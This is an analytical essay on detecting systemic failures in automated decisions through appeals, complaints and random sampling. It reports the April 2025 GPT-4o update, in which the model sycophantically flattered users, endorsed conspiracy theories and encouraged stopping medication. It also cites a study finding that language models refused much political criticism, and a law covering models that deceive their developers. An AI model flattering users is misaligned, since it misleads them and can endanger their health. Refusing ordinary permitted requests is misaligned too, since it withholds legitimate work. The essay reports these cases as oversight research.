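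It is doubtful that agencies have learned much from tribunal decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies that accounted for 96% of the tribunal's cases. Only two could point to an agency-wide plan for learning from its decisions, and none had published one. In many cases the agency sent documents but did not attend the hearing. In October 2024, DSS announced that it would review a different set of welfare debts using its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision two months earlier that cast doubt on its method. A department may reasonably think a tribunal is wrong, but if it neither follows the decision nor gets a court to settle the question, people with the same kind of debt are in the same position as Robodebt's victims in 2017.

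### When an agency loses in court and carries on

Published court rulings with the force of precedent ought to work better. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) tested how far that was true when it reviewed people on disability benefits and stopped paying nearly half a million of them. About 200,000 later got their benefits back on appeal.

The federal appeals court for the western states held in 1981 and 1982 that the Social Security Administration (SSA) could not stop someone's benefits without evidence that their condition had improved. SSA paid the people who had won but told its own judges to keep applying the old rule to everyone else, including people in the same states who could have won in the same court. Lawyers call this practice *nonacquiescence*.

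Suppose two neighbours have the same bad back and get the same letter from SSA ending their benefits. One can pay a lawyer for two years and gets her benefits back, because the court applies its precedent. The other loses before SSA's judge, who does not apply it, and gives up. Only people who get as far as the court can use the precedent. In terms of the earlier formula, SSA had separated *c* from the law, because even if it was wrong in every case, it paid only in the cases that someone pursued.

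Samuel Estreicher and Richard Revesz, in *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (1989), gave a limited defence of the practice. SSA runs one national programme, while a dozen regional appeals courts can read the same statute differently. If the agency had to follow the first court that ruled against it, benefits would depend on where a claimant lived, and other courts would get fewer chances to consider the question. Estreicher and Revesz would therefore let an agency keep applying its own reading, but only while it was actively seeking a uniform national rule. Their defence would not cover an agency that loses, declines to appeal and continues as before, as DHS did.

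SSA made concessions only after the dispute moved beyond individual cases. Claimants brought a class action, *Lopez v. Heckler*, and in 1983 a federal judge ordered SSA to follow the rulings for everyone in the region. In 1984 Congress added a medical improvement requirement to the law. Under regulations from 1990, SSA now generally applies an appeals court's ruling to all claimants in that court's region and publishes a notice explaining how, although it can contest the issue again under certain conditions. So, as precedent, a ruling on one case can change how an agency decides others, provided the agency has accepted a duty to pass the ruling on to the people who make the first decision.

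### Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings and optional advice

The Oversight Board cannot set precedents that bind a state, but it can publish its decisions and attach recommendations to them, neither of which the Australian tribunal could do. Meta must respond to the recommendations but does not have to follow them.

The rulings alone could hardly change anything at Meta's scale. The Board's annual report for 2023 counted almost 400,000 appeals from users, and the Board decided a little over 50 cases that year, roughly one for every 7,500 appeals. Oversight Board's *Strategic Priorities* describes how the Board selects cases based on themes that emerge from the appeals, including automated moderation and AI. A case can therefore stand in for thousands of others if the Board finds the shared cause and Meta acts on it.

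In one case, someone at Meta had added a Colombian cartoon of police officers beating a man to a database of banned images, and software then removed it whenever a user posted it. The Verge reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% had won. Meta's reviewers had therefore reversed the same mistake about 210 times while the software kept repeating it. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and nobody had connected the appeals to the database entry. Meta took the cartoon out of the database only after the Oversight Board had chosen the case. The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals routinely trigger a check of the entry itself.

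Meta seems to accept much of this advice. By December 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations and Meta had implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), which relays the Board's five-year report. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had committed to implementing 80% of 326 recommendations or to exploring whether it could, though a commitment to explore is much weaker than one to implement. Of the 30 recommendations on enforcement in the company's progress list for late 2025, Meta counted 7 as complete, 13 as in progress, 9 as long-term and 1 as closed to further updates.

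In both percentages, a clearer notice counts as much as a redesign of the moderation software. Measured effects are more informative, but there are few. After the Board ruled in 2022 on a post from the Iranian protests, Instagram posts with the slogan *marg bar Khamenei* ("death to Khamenei") rose by 29%, according to the same account of the five-year report. Some of that rise may reflect the protests. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company now more often tells users when it removed their post because of a government request. Over one year, the notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. These changes reached people whose cases the Board had never heard, which the Australian tribunal did not achieve.

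Meta has been slower to fix its handling of AI-generated content. The Board made its first decision on an AI-faked celebrity endorsement in 2025. In September 2026 it still found the company's deepfake rules inadequate, as Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. The Board can repeat its criticism, but it cannot order Meta to rewrite the rules.

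The Board rules on what people post, including AI-generated material, and on how Meta's people and software moderate it, but it still does not rule on AI products such as chatbots. In June 2026 it issued its first ruling on a permanent account ban, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Its work on language models is research. For Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), it asked models to write politically critical material and found that they refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. The Board could not have found that difference from a single refusal, and it did not need a user complaint to find it. However, companies do not have to act on the finding. The Board would like to work with other firms, but GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board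 Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed in April 2026 that Meta had so far declined to move forward with that plan.

### Two tracks in the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, provides for both kinds of oversight. Users can contest individual decisions, and the largest services must also examine the risks their systems create.

| | Appeals (Articles 20 and 21) | Risk assessments and audits (Articles 34 to 37) |
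|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Online platforms, except most small firms | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What starts the process | A user contests a decision | A yearly deadline, or a new feature that may greatly affect the risks |
| What the reviewer examines | One post or account | Moderation, recommendation and advertising systems, among others |
| Who reviews | The platform, then an outside body | The platform, then an auditor that it pays, under the European Commission's supervision |
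| What should follow | The platform reverses a wrong decision | The platform changes its design, rules or algorithms to reduce the risks |

Article 20 gives users a free appeal to the platform, which may not decide the appeal by software alone. Under Article 21, users can then go to a certified outside body, whose rulings do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body based in Ireland, has published an unusually detailed *Transparency Report* (2026) covering April 2025 to March 2026. In that period, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions.

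The platform lost 9,092 of those decisions, or 88%. But 7,378 of these were default decisions, which the centre made in the user's favour because the platform had not sent the disputed content. They show that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether it had been wrong. In the 2,907 cases where the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

Account suspensions show how a deployer can prevent individual review. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could judge fewer than 150 on the content, because in the rest platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the post that had led to the ban. In those cases, a user may receive a favourable ruling and still have no account, and the centre learns nothing about why the platform's system suspended it. Platforms also do not consistently report whether they carry out the centre's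 rulings.

Where the centre does see the content, its cases begin to show patterns. It disagreed with platforms in 70% of disputes over reported hate speech that they had left up. Like any overturn rate, that figure covers only disputed decisions, but it gives platforms and regulators a good reason to investigate. The centre has passed such evidence to the European Commission and the national regulators for a report on systemic risks, so single disputes can inform system-level oversight.

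Before the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was final, Daphne Keller, a platform-law scholar at Stanford, doubted that so much individual process would be worth the money. In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022), she pointed out that YouTube alone might have to run the procedure for about four billion removed comments a year. She wrote that many appeals are groundless and that platforms might improve more if they spent the money on checking random samples. Small platforms do receive many useless appeals. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals at Tumblr from people whose reports had failed. Of these, 144 did not contest a decision on a report at all, 8 failed and 1 succeeded. Keller also conceded that platforms may decide more carefully in the first place if they know that an outside body will check.

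System-level oversight can cover the decisions that appeals miss, and auditors must also check the appeals process itself. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. A user who lost for that reason could appeal again but would have to use the same form. The Commission can make Meta change the form for everyone, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. A fine that large could easily exceed the eightfold penalty in the earlier calculation.

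Still, a power to fine doesn't show that risk assessments improve anything. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue check marks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers. Compliance with those duties is fairly easy to verify. It is much harder to judge whether a recommendation system has done enough to reduce a risk to public debate, and the platform writes the first assessment. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight*, considers the DSA a stronger basis for legitimate oversight than the Oversight Board, partly because its dispute bodies need certification. But she thinks the dispute bodies could learn from the Board's published reasoning and system-wide recommendations.

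### Does individual process belong to the system?

Douek's objection to reviewing single posts is that the platform has already made the most important choices, and nobody can appeal them. The platform decides which rules to automate, at what confidence score the software removes a post, and how many moderators to hire for each language.

Suppose a platform can set its hate-speech filter to one of two levels. Each day, the strict setting wrongly removes 4,000 posts and misses 2,000 hateful ones, while the lenient setting wrongly removes 1,000 and misses 5,000. Under either setting, reviewers should restore the wrongly removed posts they get and take down the hateful ones the filter missed. They can decide every case correctly without learning which setting is better, because that depends on how many errors of each kind there are and how much harm each kind does, and no case file contains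 that information. According to Jotwell's review of Douek's work, restoring a post also does not fix problems with training and institutional design.

Douek proposes that platforms publish yearly moderation plans and compliance reports, and that a government agency oversee audits and quality checks. In her reply in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, Klonick agrees that rulings on single posts often come too late, offer users too little and are a poor guide to what the system should change. But she argues that if moderation is a system of connected parts, appeals are one of those parts, and removing or neglecting them changes the whole system. Her earlier research on platforms found that human decisions about reported posts fed back into the software that screened later ones.

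She also doubts that Douek's remedies would avoid the charge of theatre. Companies can perform for an auditor as well as for an appeal board, and she cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that workers in a factory hid more of what they did when they were watched more closely. She worries most about a government agency with the power to enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on people's speech. That objection is specific to speech and has much less force against a regulator that checks whether welfare software calculates debts correctly.

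Klonick is right that appeals can carry information into the rest of the system, and the cartoon case shows how useful that information can be. But the same case supports Douek, because the image stayed in the database despite about 210 successful appeals until the Board stepped in. Appeals become part of a working system when someone has the job of counting them, looking for a common cause and changing the software. Meta had appeals but nobody with that job, and DHS had nobody doing it either, with far worse results. Even with excellent feedback from appeals, a platform would still have to choose between the strict and the lenient filter, and Douek's audits and plans seem better suited to that choice than any number of appeals.

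### Judges who see the same mistake again and again

The law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus make a more hopeful case for individual review in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (2018). They write about American federal courts, which hear thousands of appeals a year from people denied disability benefits by SSA or permission to stay by immigration judges. They argue that judges who hear many similar appeals can recognise an entrenched problem in how an agency decides cases and can press the agency to deal with it. They call this *problem-oriented oversight* and distinguish it from correcting errors and setting precedents. Their argument responds to critics who had called this review an expensive way to correct a small share of the errors.

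In 2005, Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that over the previous year the court had overturned the immigration appeals board, at least in part, in 40% of 136 cases, compared with 18% of other civil cases in which the government was defending a judgment. He concluded that the board's decisions had fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice. In January 2006 the Attorney General ordered a review of the immigration courts, and in August he announced 22 reforms. Other courts and the press were also complaining, so the reforms can't be credited to the opinion alone. But by combining the results of 136 cases, Posner gave evidence about the board as an institution, which a plain reversal could not have done.

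To notice a fault in the system, a judge must see enough of the cases it affects. Suppose a fault produces 5,000 wrong decisions and 1% of them end up in court. If those 50 cases go at random to 100 judges, each judge sees half a case on average, and probably only one or two see three or more. If the same 50 go to five judges, each sees about ten. A small specialist tribunal can therefore notice a fault that a large general court would miss, even if the general court has better judges. Pooling all the judges' rulings would have the same effect.

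The fault also has to be visible in the file. With averaging, any tribunal member could see that DHS had divided a year's income by 26. A biased filter or a badly set threshold may leave no trace in a single record. The selection of cases can also hide a fault. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed refusals themselves, so outside reviewers see few of the weakest refusals. In suspension disputes, Appeals Centre Europe has thousands of similar cases but almost none of the posts involved.

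Finally, someone at the agency has to respond. Robodebt met the first two conditions fairly well but failed this one completely. Tribunal members saw the same method repeatedly and explained in writing what was wrong with it, but the department had no system for reading their explanations and good reason not to publicize them. Federal judges have an advantage here because they publish their opinions and the government cannot easily ignore a court that keeps reversing it, although SSA tried to in the 1980s.

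Judges can also reach different conclusions about similar cases. In a 2016 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, Gelbach and Marcus found that district courts sent about 45% of disability cases back to the Social Security Administration, with large differences between districts. An agency that loses often in one city and seldom in another may blame the judges rather than its own process. Gelbach and Marcus's argument is therefore strongest where several courts independently describe the same fault.

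AI systems add a timing problem. Disability rules and hearing procedures change slowly, so a judge can still learn how SSA works today from a case that is three years old. A company may replace its AI model several times in that period. By the time ten similar appeals have reached one judge, the company may have retired the model that caused them, and the new model may make a different mistake.

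## How individual reports and random samples reveal a systemic failure

Individual complaints about an AI model can expose a fault in the system if someone collects them and looks for a pattern. Many complaints about a new model can appear online within days, while a judge may need years to see ten similar appeals. Most people who complain will never appeal, and many have no formal decision to appeal.

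In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) define *aggregated individual reporting* as collecting reports from people affected by one AI system and analysing them together to evaluate that system. The *evaluated system* might be ChatGPT, or a loan algorithm that several banks use. The *affected population* can include people who never use the software, such as patients whose doctors use AI to write up appointments. The *administrator*, which gathers and analyses the reports, may be the company that runs the system, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

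People report specific experiences with an AI system, an administrator combines their reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain patterns lead the administrator to act. For example, a hospital that collects doctors' comments on its note-writing software might find that the software often garbles the instructions for medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and press the supplier to fix the problem.

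Administrators need many reports because AI errors are harder to trace than ordinary software bugs. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* that one bug report can be enough for an engineer to find and fix a bug, whereas one wrong answer from an AI model may be a random slip. They trained a model to detect whether people in photographs wore glasses, with more than 99% accuracy. They paid online workers to describe each of its mistakes in a sentence and built a tool that groups similar descriptions. AI practitioners used the tool to find consistent failures, and the model improved when the researchers retrained it with more examples of those cases.

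Public reporting systems of this type exist for vaccines and aviation, but Dai and colleagues knew of none in mainstream use for AI in June 2026. Many complaint systems stop after the first step. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing those complaints together, even though the procedure focuses on answering one customer at a time.

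### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of user complaints changing an AI system involved no formal reporting system. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The updated model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model uncritically praised virtually any idea, including destructive ones. Users posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

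OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response day by day. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back first and paying users were due to follow later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days from release to rollback.

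OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company was already aggregating individual reactions, but the ratings recorded only whether users liked an answer, while the complaints after the release explained what was wrong with the answers.

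Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter (now X) worked as a rough aggregation system. Likes and reposts pushed the complaints to the top of people's feeds and showed that many users had the same problem. This fault was well suited to being noticed that way because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A fault that made the model slightly worse at explaining drug doses in Tamil could do more harm and attract far less attention. Each affected user would see one unremarkable wrong answer, might not recognise it as wrong, and would have no reason to think others had the same problem.

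Reddit threads from around the same time described people who had developed "spiritual delusions" during long exchanges with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the update, so the update could not fully explain them and restoring the old model could not fully solve them. Dai and colleagues contrast OpenAI's quick rollback with the lack of a comparably decisive response to these reports. They suspect that long personal stories on Reddit showed a pattern less effectively than a flood of similar posts, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix. The difficulty of fixing it seems the more important reason, since OpenAI could replace the sycophantic model with an earlier one but had no such quick remedy for the delusions.

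### Testing whether one group reports too often

Waiting for complaints to go viral is a poor way to find a fault that affects a minority. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a system harms one group more than others. The administrator compares the group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who has dealt with the system. If the group is heavily overrepresented in the reports, the system may be harming that group more often.

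Take a group that makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants and files 35 of the first 100 reports about its loan software. The test compares two possibilities, that the group's long-run share of reports is 20% or that it is 30%. A report from the group is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 times as likely under the second possibility as under the first. A report from anyone else is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 times as likely. The administrator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.875 as each report arrives. After 100 reports, the score is

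1.5³⁵ × 0.875⁶⁵ ≈ 248

This score, called a likelihood ratio, means the reports are about 248 times as likely if the group's share is 30% as they are if it is 20%.

The administrator raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the group's true share is 20%, each new report multiplies the score on average by 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, so the administrator can check the score after every report and stop at any time. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly would make a false alarm much more likely.

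Testing more groups requires a higher alarm level, because each group adds another chance of a false alarm. The level is the number of groups divided by the accepted risk. For ten groups and a 5% risk it is 200, which a score of 248 would still exceed. Dai and colleagues' own "betting-style" test works similarly, but it adjusts the two multipliers as reports arrive, so the administrator does not have to choose a figure like 30% in advance.

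The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US government's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System and fed them into the test in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. The betting-style test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It identified boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, around the time regulators authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. Medical researchers later confirmed the pattern with far more data.

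The researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis. They also had to multiply separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated. Still, the result suggests that a few dozen reports can be enough to find a large difference. Small groups are harder to protect, because if a system harms two groups at the same rate, the test will usually detect the harm to the larger group first.

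### When a group is more willing to report

The score of 248 shows that the group files more than its share of reports, but this may be because its members are more likely to report errors, not because the software makes more errors about them. Suppose the bank's software wrongly refuses 10% of applicants in every group, and this group makes up 200 of 1,000 applicants. The software then wrongly refuses 20 people in the group and 80 others. If half of those 20 report it but only a quarter of the 80 do, the bank receives 10 reports from the group and 20 from everyone else. The group files 33% of the reports even though the software wrongly refuses every group at the same rate.

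When 33% is expected, 35 reports out of 100 are unremarkable. If the group's share stayed at 35%, a test of 35% against 33% would need about 4,800 reports to reach an alarm level of 20. Even then, the administrator would have to know that the group was exactly twice as willing to report, which the reports don't show.

Underreporting, the opposite problem, may be worse. If the software harms the group twice as often as everyone else but its members are half as likely to report harm, the group files 20% of the reports, the same as its share of applicants, and the test doesn't detect the disparity. People who distrust officials or don't know about the reporting system could suffer serious harm without triggering an alarm.

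Dai and colleagues make the assumption explicit. The administrator decides how much more willing than average any group could plausibly be to report, and divides the group's overrepresentation by that factor. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 1.25 times as willing to report as average, the system harms its members at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 / 1.25). In the loan example, half of the group's wrongly refused applicants report, compared with 30% of all wrongly refused applicants, so the factor is 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67. This explains almost all of the group's overrepresentation.

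A bank that disputes the result will challenge that assumption, so an administrator should show how the conclusion changes under different ones. In the vaccine study, the researchers repeated the test with a stricter threshold of three times the expected share, and the test still identified young men on April 5, after 80 reports. A result that holds when the assumption changes is much harder to dismiss. But varying the assumption does not help against organised campaigns of false reports, or when nobody knows even roughly how willing each group is to report.

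### What a random sample can and cannot rule out

Random sampling, which the US health department's inspector general used to review insurers' refusals, avoids the problem because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. In the loan example, a reviewer could draw 500 applications at random from the group and 500 from everyone else. Error rates near 10% in both samples would suggest that the group was more willing to report. If the rates were 20% for the group and 10% for everyone else, the software would be treating the group worse.

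A sample with no errors is easy to overinterpret. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a system that makes a million decisions, it has these consequences:

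| Random decisions checked without finding an error | Highest plausible error rate | Possible wrong decisions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true number may be far below these limits, or even zero. But a company that checks 300 decisions and finds no errors cannot conclude that its system works, because it has not ruled out 10,000 wrong decisions. Ruling out a rare fault this way takes a very large sample, which may be unaffordable if a doctor or lawyer has to spend an hour on each case.

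The limits are also much looser for small groups. A random sample of 300 decisions includes only about 15 from a group that makes up 5% of the population. If all 15 are correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 18%. The reviewer can solve this by sampling more decisions from the group, but has to know which group to check, and reports can supply that information.

Individual reports can also show reviewers which kind of error to look for. OpenAI could have checked thousands of random answers for factual accuracy without measuring how often GPT-4o flattered people. The rule of three is valid only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, the highest plausible error rate doubles to about 6/n.

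### Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A random sample can mislead badly when reviewers overlook errors, as happened at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board decides disputes over disability payments and other benefits for veterans. Around 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme, and experienced staff lawyers began checking randomly selected draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

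The random selection created a *natural experiment*, in which chance sorts cases much as a researcher would in a trial. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike on average, so any later difference between them would probably come from the review. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. The lawyers had reviewed 5% to 10% of drafts for almost 15 years, but the paper found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court above the Board found fault with the decision.

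Yet the Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were between 91% and 95% accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that the reviewers used an extremely deferential definition of error. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had cleared, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. That figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is better evidence because those choices did not determine which drafts the lawyers checked.

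Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board used it both to correct errors and to produce an accuracy figure, and every error the lawyers recorded lowered that figure. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme mainly gave Congress an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who worked on both studies, had run the Board's quality review office and had come to doubt that its work helped veterans.

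Judges who learned from the memos might also have written better decisions in cases that the lawyers did not review, and the experiment's comparison would not detect an improvement in both groups. But later figures show little sign of one. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023), a director at the US Government Accountability Office, told Congress that over the previous three fiscal years the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed.

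By then the Board was checking about 300 drafts a month, which it calculated was enough to estimate its yearly accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. But the reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and judges could ignore their memos. The Board had also lost some of the data behind its accuracy rates. More importantly, it had not fully analysed why its most common errors occurred or why the court kept returning its decisions.

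The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) identifies questions that anyone designing such a programme has to answer, including who reviews decisions, how reviewers select them and what counts as an error. An external overseer should ask the same questions before accepting a company's claim that its AI is 95% accurate. An agency or company that grades its own decisions has an incentive to choose a lenient standard, even if it draws the cases at random.

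### AI incident reporting in 2026

Legislators have begun to require the companies that build and run AI to report certain events, mostly severe ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline for reporting is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

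California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries caused by stolen models or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An insurer's algorithm that cuts off thousands of patients a few days early would not meet it. The EU's rule might cover this harm if the cuts broke a law protecting fundamental rights, but someone would first have to recognise the violation.

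Public databases cover a wider range of events and rely heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI, held more than 750 incidents when its editors reviewed it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concludes that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. Such a catalogue can warn a company about a type of failure but usually can't show how often a particular system fails.

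A list of incidents lacks a *denominator*, the number of times people used the system. Forty reports from ten million uses is four per million, while ten reports from 100,000 uses is 100 per million. The list would make the first system look worse, although its reported failure rate is 25 times lower. Aviation has had denominators for decades. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) cites an 81-fold fall in airline deaths since 1970, after adjusting for passenger miles, and notes that researchers had no comparable way to track AI incidents.

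External overseers still lack a random sample of cases for most AI systems. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They could identify the most common harms and failures in the reports, but could not calculate how often a child using a given product came to harm. They acknowledge that their results depend on what gets reported.

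Sidhu and colleagues also found disagreement about what to count. Some definitions include near misses and others require actual harm. Nobody has settled whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, which matters a great deal for systemic failures. Suppose one badly chosen threshold causes 10,000 claims to be wrongly refused. Recording this as a single incident hides the scale of the harm. Separate records would show the scale, but they would also need to link each decision to the threshold to reveal the common cause.

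Other gaps make the evidence harder to collect. Companies have no common method for deciding which warning signs deserve attention, and the signs may be scattered across the model's developer, a cloud provider and the business that uses the model. Detailed logs help investigators but can expose users' private information. Researchers have done little work on helping ordinary people report problems, even though Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automated monitoring should work unusually well for failures in running a cloud service. A wrongful refusal of benefits is probably harder for software to detect, so reports from the people affected are more important there.

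*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out the basic choices for a reporting system: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. For an overseer to detect a systemic failure, each report would also need to identify the version of the system involved. Otherwise the overseer might combine complaints about two different models, or keep investigating a fault the company has already fixed.

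### What an overseer needs in order to act

An overseer that receives 100 reports and calculates a score of 248 has good reason to investigate. Calculating the score requires knowing what share of the system's decisions concerned each group, which usually only the deployer knows. To investigate, the overseer needs a random sample of decisions, with enough information about each to judge whether it was right. People outside the deployer should check the decisions against a standard the overseer has chosen. Without the power to demand records of these decisions, an overseer may have strong evidence of unequal reporting but no way to find out whether the harm is also unequal.

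Outsiders without that power have to rely on public pressure. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to collect examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. Dai and colleagues report that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of them, and that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare, which pools pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had more success, because drivers used its figures to organise and the results contributed to new legislation. Such projects often depend on grants, and some close when the money runs out.

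An overseer should also decide in advance what result will make it act, and it can reasonably require less evidence for an investigation than for an order. An investigation prompted by a false alarm takes some staff time and a few hundred case files, while an unnecessary order to change the software could introduce new errors for everyone who depends on it. A high score in the reports should therefore be enough for the overseer to obtain a random sample, and it should normally confirm the harm in that sample before ordering a lasting change.

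If the harm is severe and continuing, waiting for the sample may be worse than acting on incomplete evidence. OpenAI restored its old model before it fully understood what had gone wrong, which was sensible because the old version was available and the switch was easy to reverse. OpenAI could do this within days because it owned the model, saw the feedback and needed nobody's permission. A regulator would have had to get the evidence from OpenAI and find a legal basis for ordering the rollback.

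## How courts moved from single complaints to orders over whole school systems and prisons

Between 1955 and 1978, lawsuits over segregated schools and violent prisons required American judges to find a legal basis for system-level remedies. The judges first issued orders about particular children and particular punishments. When the institutions changed little, the judges issued wider orders and eventually supervised whole school districts and a state's entire prison system.

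### *Brown II* and the placement laws

In 1954 the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states may not segregate public schools by race, but it left open what school districts had to do. It asked the lawyers whether it should write detailed orders itself, appoint a special master to recommend them, or send the cases back to local courts with general directions. In *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (1955), usually called *Brown II*, it sent the cases back to the local courts. School boards had the main responsibility for solving local problems, and judges would check that the boards were acting in good faith.

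*Brown II* was ambiguous about how much school systems had to change. The Court wrote of a "transition to a racially nondiscriminatory school system" and let judges consider buildings, buses, staff and attendance zones. But its formal order was to admit "the parties to these cases" without discrimination and "with all deliberate speed". A state that wanted to change as little as possible could treat desegregation as deciding which individual children to admit.

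By 1958, ten states had passed *pupil placement laws*, which required a separate decision about each child's school. Alabama's law followed a North Carolina act of March 1955, according to *Supreme Court Allows Alabama to Evade Mandate for Racial Integration*, by the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity. The Alabama law did not list race among the more than a dozen factors that school boards had to weigh, which included classroom space, the child's "psychological qualification", the home environment and the risk of "friction or disorder".

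In August 1957 four Black families in Birmingham petitioned the school board to let their children attend the schools nearest their homes. The law gave the board 30 days to answer. The superintendent had the children tested and interviewed their parents. The state's superintendent of education warned the families in writing that if they refused to cooperate, they would "in effect invite the abolishment of the public schools". The board had still not decided when the families sued in December.

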